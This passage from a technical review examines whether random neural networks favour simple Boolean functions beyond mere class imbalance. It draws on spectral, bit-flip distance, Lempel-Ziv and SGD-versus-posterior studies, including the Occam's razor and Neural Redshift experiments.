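For small angles the last term is close to θ³/(3π), which makes the new angle about θ − θ²/(3π). The reciprocal of the angle therefore grows by about 1/(3π) per layer. After L layers,

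1/θ_L ≈ 1/θ₀ + L/(3π).

Once L is large, the starting angle θ₀ hardly matters, and every pair of inputs has an angle of about 3π/L. The chance that two inputs get different labels is then about 3/L, whether they differ in one bit or in all seven. Almost every draw from the prior is therefore a constant function, and in the remaining draws the inputs with the minority label are scattered almost at random.

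This happens when L is well above 3π/θ₀, which is about 12 layers for neighboring seven-bit inputs. Longer inputs keep their structure through more layers, because flipping one bit is a smaller change. For inputs with 784 bits, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, 3π/θ₀ is about 130 layers.

Threshold terms can change the result by making correlations approach 1 exponentially. Each layer then multiplies the remaining gap by nearly the same factor for all pairs, so close pairs stay proportionally closer than distant ones. Such a network also ends up computing constant functions in nearly all cases, but the rare non-constant ones keep some structure.

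### The same question in terms of frequencies

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, split the prior in a way that makes the two factors easier to see. With inputs coded as −1 and +1, any function of n bits is a unique weighted sum of products of input bits, with one product for each subset of the inputs. Each product is the parity of its subset, and its degree is the number of bits in it. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

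½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

The product of no bits is the constant 1, which has degree 0. For a Boolean function with outputs −1 and +1, the weight of this constant is the average output, so the degree-0 term gives only the class balance. The higher-degree terms describe how the outputs are arranged across the inputs.

Yang and Salman prove that in a random, infinitely wide, fully connected network, these weights are independent and the variance of each depends only on its degree. An entropy-only prior corresponds to a spectrum in which the degree-0 weight may have any variance and all the other weights have the same variance.

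For the network with one hidden layer and seven inputs, the pair correlations above give the following shares of the total variance. The last column shows what the shares would be if the variance outside degree 0 were spread evenly over the other 127 products.

| Degree | Products | Share in the network | Share under an entropy-only prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 7 | 50% | 4% |
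| 2 | 21 | 15% | 11% |
| 3 to 7 | 99 | 1% | 51% |

Half of the variance is in the seven single bits, which is about 14 times as much as an entropy-only prior would put there.

Yang and Salman used their spectrum to reinterpret the 2018 experiment, and their result at first seems to favor the critics. They sampled 10⁴ networks with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and found that more than 10% of them computed the same function. In the matching infinite-width calculation, with weight and threshold variances of 2, degree 0 accounts for more than 80% of the variance. A typical network of this kind is therefore close to constant, and they use this to explain the simplicity bias that Valle Pérez and colleagues had found.

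The rest of the variance, however, is mostly in degree 1. Running their recursion for these settings gives 84% for degree 0, 13% for degree 1 and 3% for all higher degrees. The seven single bits thus account for four fifths of the variance outside class balance, compared with about one twentieth if it were spread evenly. The critics are right about what a typical draw looks like, but wrong if they conclude that the network has no other preference.

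The erf activation is an S-shaped curve much like tanh. Without threshold terms, erf networks, like tanh networks, compute only evenly split functions, and they have no variance in the even degrees. With two hidden layers, most of the variance is in degree 1. Larger weights spread it over more degrees, and at a weight variance of 4, no function appeared twice in 10⁴ draws. At 32 layers with the same weight variance, all the odd degrees have equal weight, so these networks have reached the unstructured limit of deep chaotic networks.

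Yang and Salman prove that, for any activation, the variance of a single product never increases as its degree goes from 0 to 2 to 4 and so on, or from 1 to 3 to 5 and so on. They call this a very weak form of simplicity bias, since the variances could all be equal. But it does mean that a wide, fully connected network cannot prefer the parity of seven bits to a single bit.

### The distance to the nearest different label

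De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd's theorem in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* concerns much longer inputs. For large n, its exact lower bound on the average distance to the nearest input with a different label is

√(n / (2π ln n))

bit flips. If all functions were equally likely, the distance would be one flip.

The proof calculates the expected number of inputs h flips away from a given input that have a different label. It multiplies the number of inputs at that distance by the chance that the output changes sign. The number of inputs grows quickly with h, but a sign change is very unlikely when h is small because the two outputs are strongly correlated. The product goes from almost zero to exponentially large when h is about ½z√(n/ln n), where z is the absolute value of the original output in standard deviations. Since z averages √(2/π), this gives the average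 distance to the nearest input with a different label.

The bound is weak for short inputs. At n = 7 it is below one flip, so it guarantees nothing there, and it reaches two flips only at about n = 120.

De Palma and his coauthors compare their networks with uniformly random functions, not with functions of the same class balance. Class imbalance alone could produce the same result, but only if it were extreme. Suppose the rarer label is scattered at random over a fraction q of inputs. Each input has n neighbors, so the chance that an input with the common label has no neighbor with the rarer one is about (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is substantial only when q is below roughly 1/n, or 1% for 100 bits.

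They drew 1,000 networks at each input length, with two hidden ReLU layers and no threshold terms, and searched exhaustively for the nearest input with a different label. Very wide networks of this depth have an almost uniform P(t), so the measurements can be compared directly with an entropy-only prior in which t is uniform. Under that prior, the chance that an input and all n of its neighbors share a label is 2/(n + 2), by the rule of succession.

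| Input bits | Nearest different label more than one flip away, measured | Entropy-only prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 61.7% | 2.0% |
| 150 | 70.9% | 1.3% |

Class imbalance explains almost none of this effect, and its share shrinks as inputs get longer while the effect grows.

A second theorem shows that if random bits of an input are flipped one after another, the number of flips needed to change a deep network's label grows in proportion to n. In simulations it was about n/3, or 33 flips for 100 bits. Under the same entropy-only prior, the number would be about eight and would grow only with the logarithm of n. Under the uniform prior, it is two.

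The comparison would give a different result for very deep networks. At 50 layers without threshold terms, about 80% of very wide networks give the rarer output to fewer than 1% of inputs. For 100-bit inputs, this imbalance alone would keep most inputs more than one bit flip from a different label. For other activations, the distance to a different label still grows as √(n/ln n), but with tanh the constant factor can shrink exponentially with depth.

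### What the sampling studies controlled for

These calculations are for very wide networks. Several groups have sampled networks of ordinary width, but few of their comparisons hold class balance fixed.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the *Nature Communications* paper, makes the clearest claim of a fixed-balance bias in deep networks. Its appendix states that among functions of any given entropy there is a further bias toward low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and gives the string 0101... as the example. It cites the 2019 work as evidence, but the fixed-balance samples in that work came from perceptrons, so they do not test the claim for deep networks. Given the results above, the claim is probably true of ordinary ReLU networks.

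Their new data, from the ten-layer tanh networks already described, are harder to interpret. They plotted the total probability at each level of complexity, using three measures: Lempel-Ziv complexity, entropy, and the size of a Boolean formula. In all three plots, small weights gave a wide range of complexities, while large weights gave mostly complex functions. The team took this agreement as a sign that the choice of measure hardly matters. It also means that entropy alone is enough to produce the difference between small and large weights, so these plots cannot show that anything else contributes to it.

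In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared the sensitivity of random transformers with that of random LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. Sensitivity is the chance that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. They mostly used 20-bit inputs, and they drew weights from wide uniform and Gaussian distributions and from the settings engineers use in practice. Transformers were heavily skewed toward low sensitivity. LSTMs were more sensitive, but still less so than uniformly random functions, whose sensitivity is close to 1/2.

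That baseline also doesn't fix class balance. A function that gives one label to a fraction p of its inputs, scattered at random, has a sensitivity of about 2p(1 − p), so a function with very unequal classes has low sensitivity however its labels are arranged. Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that a function that depends on a single input has the highest possible entropy and very low sensitivity, and they plotted entropy against sensitivity for 200,000 sampled networks with seven inputs. But they did not compare each function's sensitivity with the 2p(1 − p) expected from its balance. That comparison would separate the effect of class balance from the effect of how the labels are arranged, using the kind of data they already had.

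Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, avoided the problem by using networks with a real-valued output. They evaluated random networks on a grid of points, mostly in two dimensions, and broke each resulting surface into waves of different frequencies. Their main score is the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

C = Σ k f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k), with k starting at 1.

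The sum leaves out k = 0, so adding a constant to the whole output does not change the score. A function that is constant apart from faint random noise would score as complex. Low scores therefore suggest smooth structure, not just a large average value.

ReLU networks had low complexity at every depth and weight size tested, with almost no variation between random draws. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations became much more complex as depth or weight size increased. Connections that skip layers lowered complexity, multiplying signals together raised it, and width made no difference. A network built to draw all frequencies equally produced random functions that looked like white noise. The preference for smooth functions therefore comes from particular components, not from neural networks in general.

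The finding that depth does not harm ReLU networks can hold alongside the loss of structure on seven-bit inputs, and the formula for 1/θ_L suggests why. Neighboring points on a fine grid start at a very small angle, so they remain closer than distant points through many layers, but seven-bit inputs have no such close neighbors.

Teney and colleagues also tested untrained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with randomly drawn weights. They generated 100 tokens from each network by always taking the most probable next token, and measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 of these sequences. The sequences were fairly simple, and how simple depended on the activation function. The same objection applies here, because a sequence that repeats one token also gets a low score.

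### Lempel-Ziv complexity rewards imbalance

Lempel-Ziv complexity causes this difficulty whenever researchers use it without fixing t. Under the definition used for truth tables, a seven-bit function that outputs 1 on a single row scores between 17.5 and 24.5, depending on the row. The function that copies the last bit scores 21. The measure therefore gives similar scores to a function with one exception at an arbitrary place and a function whose outputs alternate regularly between 0 and 1.

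For long strings of independent random bits, the number of words, suitably scaled, approaches the entropy of the source. A string with few 1s therefore scores low even if the 1s are placed at random.

To obtain functions over a range of Lempel-Ziv complexities, Mingard and colleagues (2023) chose a number of 1s, shuffled the string at random, and repeated this a million times for each number. Shuffling produces structure only by chance, yet this method covered enough of the complexity range to supply their target functions. They note that it favors strings with both low complexity and low entropy, and for some experiments they repeated short random strings instead.

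The total probability at each level of complexity has the same weakness. They report that this total is nearly flat for tanh networks with small weights, so simple and complex functions are about equally common among the draws. An entropy-only prior could come close to any such curve if its P(t) gave more probability to the class balances whose shuffled strings have the required complexity scores.

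Comparing each function with shuffled copies of its own truth table, or grouping functions by t as the 2019 perceptron study did, would remove the confound with class balance. Scores on evenly split functions are the most useful, because a low Lempel-Ziv score there can only come from how the 0s and 1s are arranged.

### Parity and the kind of structure that networks favor

ReLU networks disfavor parity, whereas a general preference for short descriptions would favor it. In the one-layer network without threshold terms, the parity of seven bits has a probability of exactly zero at any width. Each ReLU unit's output on an input minus its output on the opposite input equals the unit's weighted sum on the original input. The same difference for the whole network is therefore also a weighted sum of the bits. With seven bits, opposite inputs have opposite parities, so if the network computed parity,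 this weighted sum would too, but no perceptron can compute parity.

Threshold terms make parity possible but don't make it likely. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, since flipping any input bit changes its output, and all its weight is at the highest degree. For any Boolean function, sensitivity is the average degree of its products, weighted by their squared coefficients, divided by n. A single-input function has a sensitivity of 1/n, a typical random table about 1/2, and parity 1. Wide ReLU networks favor low degrees, which means they favor low sensitivity. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd point out that functions that tolerate many bit flips have short descriptions, but many other functions with short descriptions do not tolerate them.

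An example from the 2023 paper by Mingard and colleagues fits this account. They chose two regular, evenly split functions of five bits, whose output strings repeat 0011 and 1001. They describe the second as simple but improbable, because it never appeared in 10⁸ draws from their tanh network. The first function copies the second-to-last bit. The second outputs 1 when the last two bits are equal, which makes it the negated parity of those bits, and it is twice as sensitive as the first.

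But its absence doesn't show that the network is biased against it. There are about 601 million evenly split functions of five bits. If every draw were evenly split and all these functions were equally likely, we would expect this function to appear only 0.17 times in 10⁸ draws. The sample shows only that the network does not strongly favor it.

The same arithmetic applies to a result from Bhattamishra and colleagues, who drew 10 million transformers with five input bits and never found parity. If the second factor were flat, we would expect parity to appear at most 0.02 times in that sample, so we cannot tell from this result whether there is a bias against parity.

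Among their 10 million small LSTMs with uniformly drawn weights, about one in 30,000 computed parity. Parity outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs, so no entropy-only prior can give it a probability above one in 601 million. The LSTMs' rate is at least 20,000 times higher. This is direct evidence that a network with hidden units can strongly favor some functions over others with the same class balance, even when the favored function is parity, the most sensitive kind. An LSTM reads one bit at a time and can compute parity by keeping a single bit of memory and flipping it at every 1.

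What counts as simple therefore depends on the architecture. For transformers, Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest a possible cause of the low sensitivity. In their random transformers, attention tended to concentrate as it does in "hard-attention" models, which can compute only what shallow circuits of "and" and "or" gates can, and such circuits have low average sensitivity. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) extends the idea to trained transformers and argues that the preference for low sensitivity makes some Boolean functions harder for them to learn when the input bits are noisy.

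## What learning balanced targets shows about the prior

Training tests the prior in a way that random sampling cannot, because training labels rule out the constant functions. One example of each class excludes both constants, and 32 examples of each also exclude every function that gives either output fewer than 32 times.

Suppose a learner starts from the prior over functions and discards every function that disagrees with a training set S. The rest keep their relative probabilities:

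P(f given S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise.

P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The new distribution, called the posterior, doesn't depend on how much probability the prior gave to constants. A network that computes a constant in 99.9% of random draws can therefore learn as well as one that does so in 1% of draws, as long as the functions that fit have the same relative probabilities in both.

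An entropy-only prior gives every unseen input the same chance of a 1, so its error on an evenly split target is close to 50%. The error can differ slightly from 50% because the training and test sets have opposite imbalances. If 35 of 64 training labels are 1s, only 29 of the other 64 labels are. Averaged over random training sets, a learner that always guesses the more common training label is wrong on about 53.5% of unseen rows, and one that always guesses the rarer label is wrong on about 46.5%. The error of every entropy-only prior falls within this range. A much lower error on an evenly split target therefore requires a preference among functions with the same class balance, which must come from the prior or the training procedure.

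### The Occam's razor experiments

The experiments in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* used networks with seven input bits and ten layers of 40 tanh neurons. The researchers drew the initial weights at a scale of either 1 or 8. At scale 1, the prior is close to that of a ReLU network, and at scale 8, the prior has a weaker simplicity bias. They trained each network on 64 randomly chosen inputs until it labeled all of them correctly, then measured its error on the other 64. They repeated this 1,000 times for each target function, with new initial weights each time. They compared the results with those of an unbiased learner, which picks at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training labels.

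The unbiased learner did no better than chance on any target. The networks made fewer errors on targets with lower Lempel-Ziv complexity. The scale-1 networks did much better than the scale-8 networks on the simpler targets, but both did poorly on very complex ones. The scale-1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the scale-8 networks usually learned a more complex one.

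These results are not strong evidence of a preference for structure, because the simple targets were not evenly split between 0s and 1s. The targets were the shuffled strings from the 2023 preprint by Mingard and colleagues, one for each level of complexity. Shuffling seldom produces structure, so the low-complexity targets were the ones with few 1s.

A rough count indicates that these targets are lopsided. One of the simpler ones has a complexity of 31.5, or an average of 4.5 Lempel-Ziv words. A string with a single 1 scores at most 24.5, so this target has at least two 1s. Fewer than about 2³⁷ (roughly 10¹¹) strings have so few words, but there are 10¹⁸ ways to place 14 ones. A million shuffles at each value of t would therefore be unlikely to produce such a low score with more than about 14 ones, and the target probably has far fewer. By the same reasoning, even a target with a complexity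 of 66.5 is almost certainly not evenly split between 0s and 1s.

An entropy-only prior predicts a similar error curve. If t is uniform and the learner samples its answer from the posterior, the expected error after 64 examples depends on the target's class balance.

| 1s in the target's truth table | Expected error on unseen rows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 16 | 23% |
| 32 | 38% |
| 64 | 50% |

Since shuffled strings with more 1s also have higher complexity, error rises with complexity even though this learner ignores structure. The gap between the two weight scales could have the same cause. Large weights bring P(t) closer to that of random truth tables, nearly all of which have about as many 1s as 0s, and a learner with that prior is slow to learn that 1s are rare.

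The preprint's discussion of inductive bias includes a similar case, in which a seven-bit function is known to have exactly 32 1s. Knowing this reduces the number of possible functions by a factor of about 2 × 10⁸ (the preprint gives 10⁹) and lets us predict better than chance, even if the 1s are placed at random. Knowing that a function has 64 1s reduces the number by a factor of only 14.

A referee in the *Peer Review File* asked for tests with weight scales below 1, where untrained tanh networks should be closer to constant. The published version reports broadly the same behavior there. We would expect this from the posterior formula, since a strong preference for constant functions does no harm once the labels have ruled them out.

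### Evenly split targets in the same work

Another appendix to the preprint has more useful results for this question. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on several regular, evenly split functions. With five input bits, they used 16 of the 32 rows for training. 65,536 functions fit those 16 rows, and under an entropy-only prior, results would again be near chance.

| Five-bit target | Description | Result at weight scale 1 |
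|---|---|---|
| 0011 repeated | copy the second-to-last bit | learned |
| 1001 repeated | output 1 if the last two bits are equal | did not generalize well |
| Negated parity | output 1 if an even number of bits are 1 | worse than chance |

The first result contradicts the entropy-only account. Half of the target's outputs are 1s, so the network could not have learned it from class frequencies. A learner that chose at random among functions no more complex than the target also learned it, so a preference for low Lempel-Ziv complexity would be enough to explain the network's success.

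But that preference can't explain why the second target was harder. Both strings divide into four words whether read forward or backward, so both have a complexity of 20. They also have the same class balance, but the first function has a sensitivity of 1/5 and the second 2/5. The difference in learning therefore fits a preference for low sensitivity better than one for short descriptions.

A network biased toward giving similar inputs the same label will tend to mispredict negated parity, which is as sensitive as parity. That could explain an error above 50%, but class balance could also contribute. On any evenly split five-bit target, always predicting the more common label among 16 random training inputs gives an average error of about 57% on the other 16.

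With seven input bits and 100 training rows, the networks generalized well on both the repeated 1001 string and negated parity. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may be part of the reason. It is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a learner with no bias performs at chance on unseen rows no matter how many labels it has seen. The 28 missing labels leave about 270 million functions that fit the training data, far more than in the five-bit experiment. Training must therefore favor negated parity over the average alternative by a correspondingly larger factor to settle on it. The preference for low sensitivity in wide ReLU networks gives no reason to expect them to favor negated parity, so training may have added its own bias.

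### The nearly flat distribution over complexity

The Occam's razor work attributes the effect of weight scale to how the total probability is spread across levels of complexity. The spread is nearly even at scale 1, but at scale 8 most draws are complex functions, even though each of the simplest functions is still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* uses this distribution, P(K), to predict what training will find. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. At each complexity, the researchers averaged this quantity over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied it by P(K):

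P(K given S) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m.

After rescaling, the prediction closely matched the complexities of the functions that trained networks found, at both weight scales and for several training set sizes. Using only the closest function, or the closest 50, made little difference.

The match suggests that training roughly follows the prior. It doesn't show which property of the prior produces the match, because the researchers did not hold class balance fixed when they measured P(K), and a prior that depends only on entropy could produce a similar curve. To separate the two explanations, one could measure P(K) among evenly split functions only and use it to predict the results of training on evenly split targets.

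The same paper's experiments on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs) are less affected by this problem, because the ten classes in each dataset are about equally common. A network that used only class frequencies would therefore misclassify about 90% of the images. In these experiments too, tanh networks generalized worse with larger initial weights and more layers.

### Whether trained networks follow the prior

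Success on a balanced task would reveal little about P(f) if the training method, rather than P(f), determined which of the fitting functions a network learned. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) directly compared the functions that training finds with those that P(f) favors. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard training method. It repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples.

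In their main experiment, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, using 10,000 training images. They defined a function by its labels on 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰ functions (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) were possible. They trained the network up to a million times from different random weights and counted how often each function appeared. They then calculated the posterior of an infinitely wide version of the network, without any gradient descent, and drew a million functions from it.

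A function's frequency among the training runs was usually within a factor of ten of its frequency among the posterior draws. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability in both cases. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% after training and 1.61% for the posterior.

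The second error rate is especially informative about the prior because SGD played no part in calculating it. The infinitely wide network misclassified fewer than 2% of test images. About half of the digits are odd, so an entropy-only prior would leave the error close to 50% however many training images the learner saw. The network's prior must therefore strongly favor some functions over others with nearly the same class balance.

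The preference is also large. After 10,000 balanced labels, an entropy-only prior would give any one labeling of the test images a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. A function that appears repeatedly in a million draws has a probability of at least about 10⁻⁶, roughly 10²⁴ times higher. Only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible labelings makes three errors or fewer, yet both methods mostly found such labelings.

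A second task used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The researchers put five types of item, including shirts and coats, in one class and the remaining five, including trousers and sandals, in the other. The ten types are equally common, so the two classes are exactly the same size in the full dataset. Test errors after training were about 2%, and the functions that the networks found most often again had high posterior probabilities.

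Adding max pooling to a convolutional network reduced its average error on this task from 2.25% to 1.96%. It also raised the probability, both after training and in the posterior, of the best function found, which made a single error. Max pooling makes untrained networks more lopsided, so an architectural change can strengthen the preference for constant functions and still improve the ranking of the functions that fit balanced data.

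Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement when they classified film reviews with an LSTM and radar measurements with a small fully connected network. In an earlier paper, from 2019, they trained a seven-input network on 32 rows of a fairly simple Boolean function and compared the results with random weights that happened to fit the same rows. Most functions had similar probabilities under both methods.

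### Limits of the match

The image comparison covers only small test sets. Probabilities fall exponentially as the test set grows, so doubling its size roughly squares the number of training runs required. The posterior also comes from infinitely wide networks. Cross-entropy loss, a common measure of training error, required a further approximation, which may explain why the agreement was looser with that loss.

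Noisy labels considerably weakened the match between training and the posterior. When Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the MNIST training labels, the average error was 13.4% after training but only 5.8% for the posterior. Training still found functions that made up 99.3% of the posterior, but only 24.3% of training runs ended at a function that the posterior draws also produced.

The researchers have a heuristic explanation for both the match and its failure. A function with a high prior probability occupies a large region of weight space, so training should be more likely to find it. If these regions differ in size by many orders of magnitude, those differences should outweigh the details of the training method. When the labels are random, the functions that fit them have more similar prior probabilities, so other influences matter more. No theorem guarantees that training reaches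 a region with probability proportional to its size.

Training settings also affect the error. With Adam, a common variant of SGD, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average error on MNIST from 1.13% to 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. These differences matter in practice, but they are small compared with the gap between 2% and the 50% error expected from class balance alone.

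### Where class balance does affect learning

A preference for lopsided functions should matter more when the target is lopsided. Mingard and colleagues reported a preliminary test of this in 2019. They labeled one class of MNIST or EMNIST (a similar dataset with 47 classes of letters and digits) as 0 and all the other classes as 1. They then added a constant to the output neuron's threshold term, which changed how many inputs the untrained network mapped to 1 on average.

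They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 100 images from MNIST and 500 from EMNIST, and averaged the results over ten runs. Shifts that made the untrained networks output more 1s generally led to higher test accuracy. For the fully connected network on MNIST, accuracy peaked when the average number of 1s was close to the true number. The other combinations of network and dataset had no such peak.

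Raw accuracy is unreliable on data this imbalanced, because a classifier that always answers 1 is right about 90% of the time on the MNIST task and 98% on the EMNIST task but never finds the rare class. Mingard and colleagues therefore also measured performance on the rare class at a fixed error rate on the common one. The pattern was less clear on this measure, which followed accuracy closely in two of the experiments but not in the others. The shift also changes where training starts, so we can't use the experiments to separate an effect of the prior from an effect on the path training takes.

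A network's initial preference for one class can affect how it learns even when the data are balanced. Francazi and colleagues found that networks with such a preference learn more slowly at first, and they point out that this could affect the choice of model. Engineers often compare many settings and keep the one that performs best. If they compare them early in training, they may reject a setting only because it started with a larger imbalance.

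The effect also depends on the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics* examines Blurry loss and Piecewise-zero loss, which are designed to tolerate mislabeled examples. When an untrained network favors a few classes, these losses can fail to guide training, probably because they give little weight to examples whose labels have very low probability under the network. This helps when the labels are wrong, but if the network initially gives most classes almost no probability, most correctly labeled examples will also get little weight.

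These effects concern the speed and direction of early training. A network can show them and still eventually perform well on balanced data, because fitting the labels moves it away from its initial preference whenever the loss function allows it.

### Tasks that call for less smooth functions

Success on balanced images shows that the prior suits those images, but other balanced tasks can favor a different prior. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues looked for such tasks by letting the data determine the activation function, the response curve of each neuron. They represented the curve by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop changed the curve to improve accuracy on data left out of the inner training. Each round started from new random weights, so other networks could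 reuse the resulting curve.

They measured the complexity of a trained network by its total variation. This is the sum of all the rises and falls in the output along a straight line between two training examples, averaged over many such lines. Adding a constant to the output doesn't change this measure, so it doesn't depend on the output's average level.

On image classification, the learned curves improved accuracy only slightly over ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smooth version of it, much like the GeLU function that engineers already use. When the researchers instead asked the networks for the class number as a single numerical output, such as 3 for a picture of a 3, learned curves gave clearly higher accuracy than ReLU, and the more accurate networks had higher total variation. The images and the frequency of each class were the same in both versions, so class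 balance cannot explain the difference.

In another experiment, each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR10 photograph, and either half was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied almost entirely on the digit, and their accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with an activation function tuned for the photographs relied on them more. Both halves predicted the same training labels, so the preference had to come from the network and its training, not from the labels or their frequencies. With longer training, the tuned networks drifted back toward the digits, so the activation function was not the only influence.

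On 16 datasets of mixed tabular data, such as credit records, ordinary ReLU networks were generally less accurate than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Learned activation functions closed the gap by producing similarly sharp boundaries. Functions with low total variation worked better on some of the datasets and functions with high total variation on others, so no single level of complexity was best for all of them.

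Modular arithmetic is the closest of these tasks to parity. Adding two numbers modulo 27 means keeping only the remainder after division by 27, and parity is the sum of the input bits modulo 2. All 27 answers are equally common, and the rule can be stated in one short sentence. But a ReLU network first memorizes the training examples and generalizes only much later, a delay known as grokking. Teney and colleagues nearly eliminated the delay by using a learned activation function that resembled a sine wave, and training converged about ten times faster.

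These comparisons favor the learned functions somewhat, because the outer loop used data from the task to choose them. The comparisons still show that ReLU networks can be poorly suited to a balanced target with a short description. Modular addition is simple to write down, but its output changes abruptly between neighboring inputs, so a prior that favors smooth functions does little to help a network learn it.
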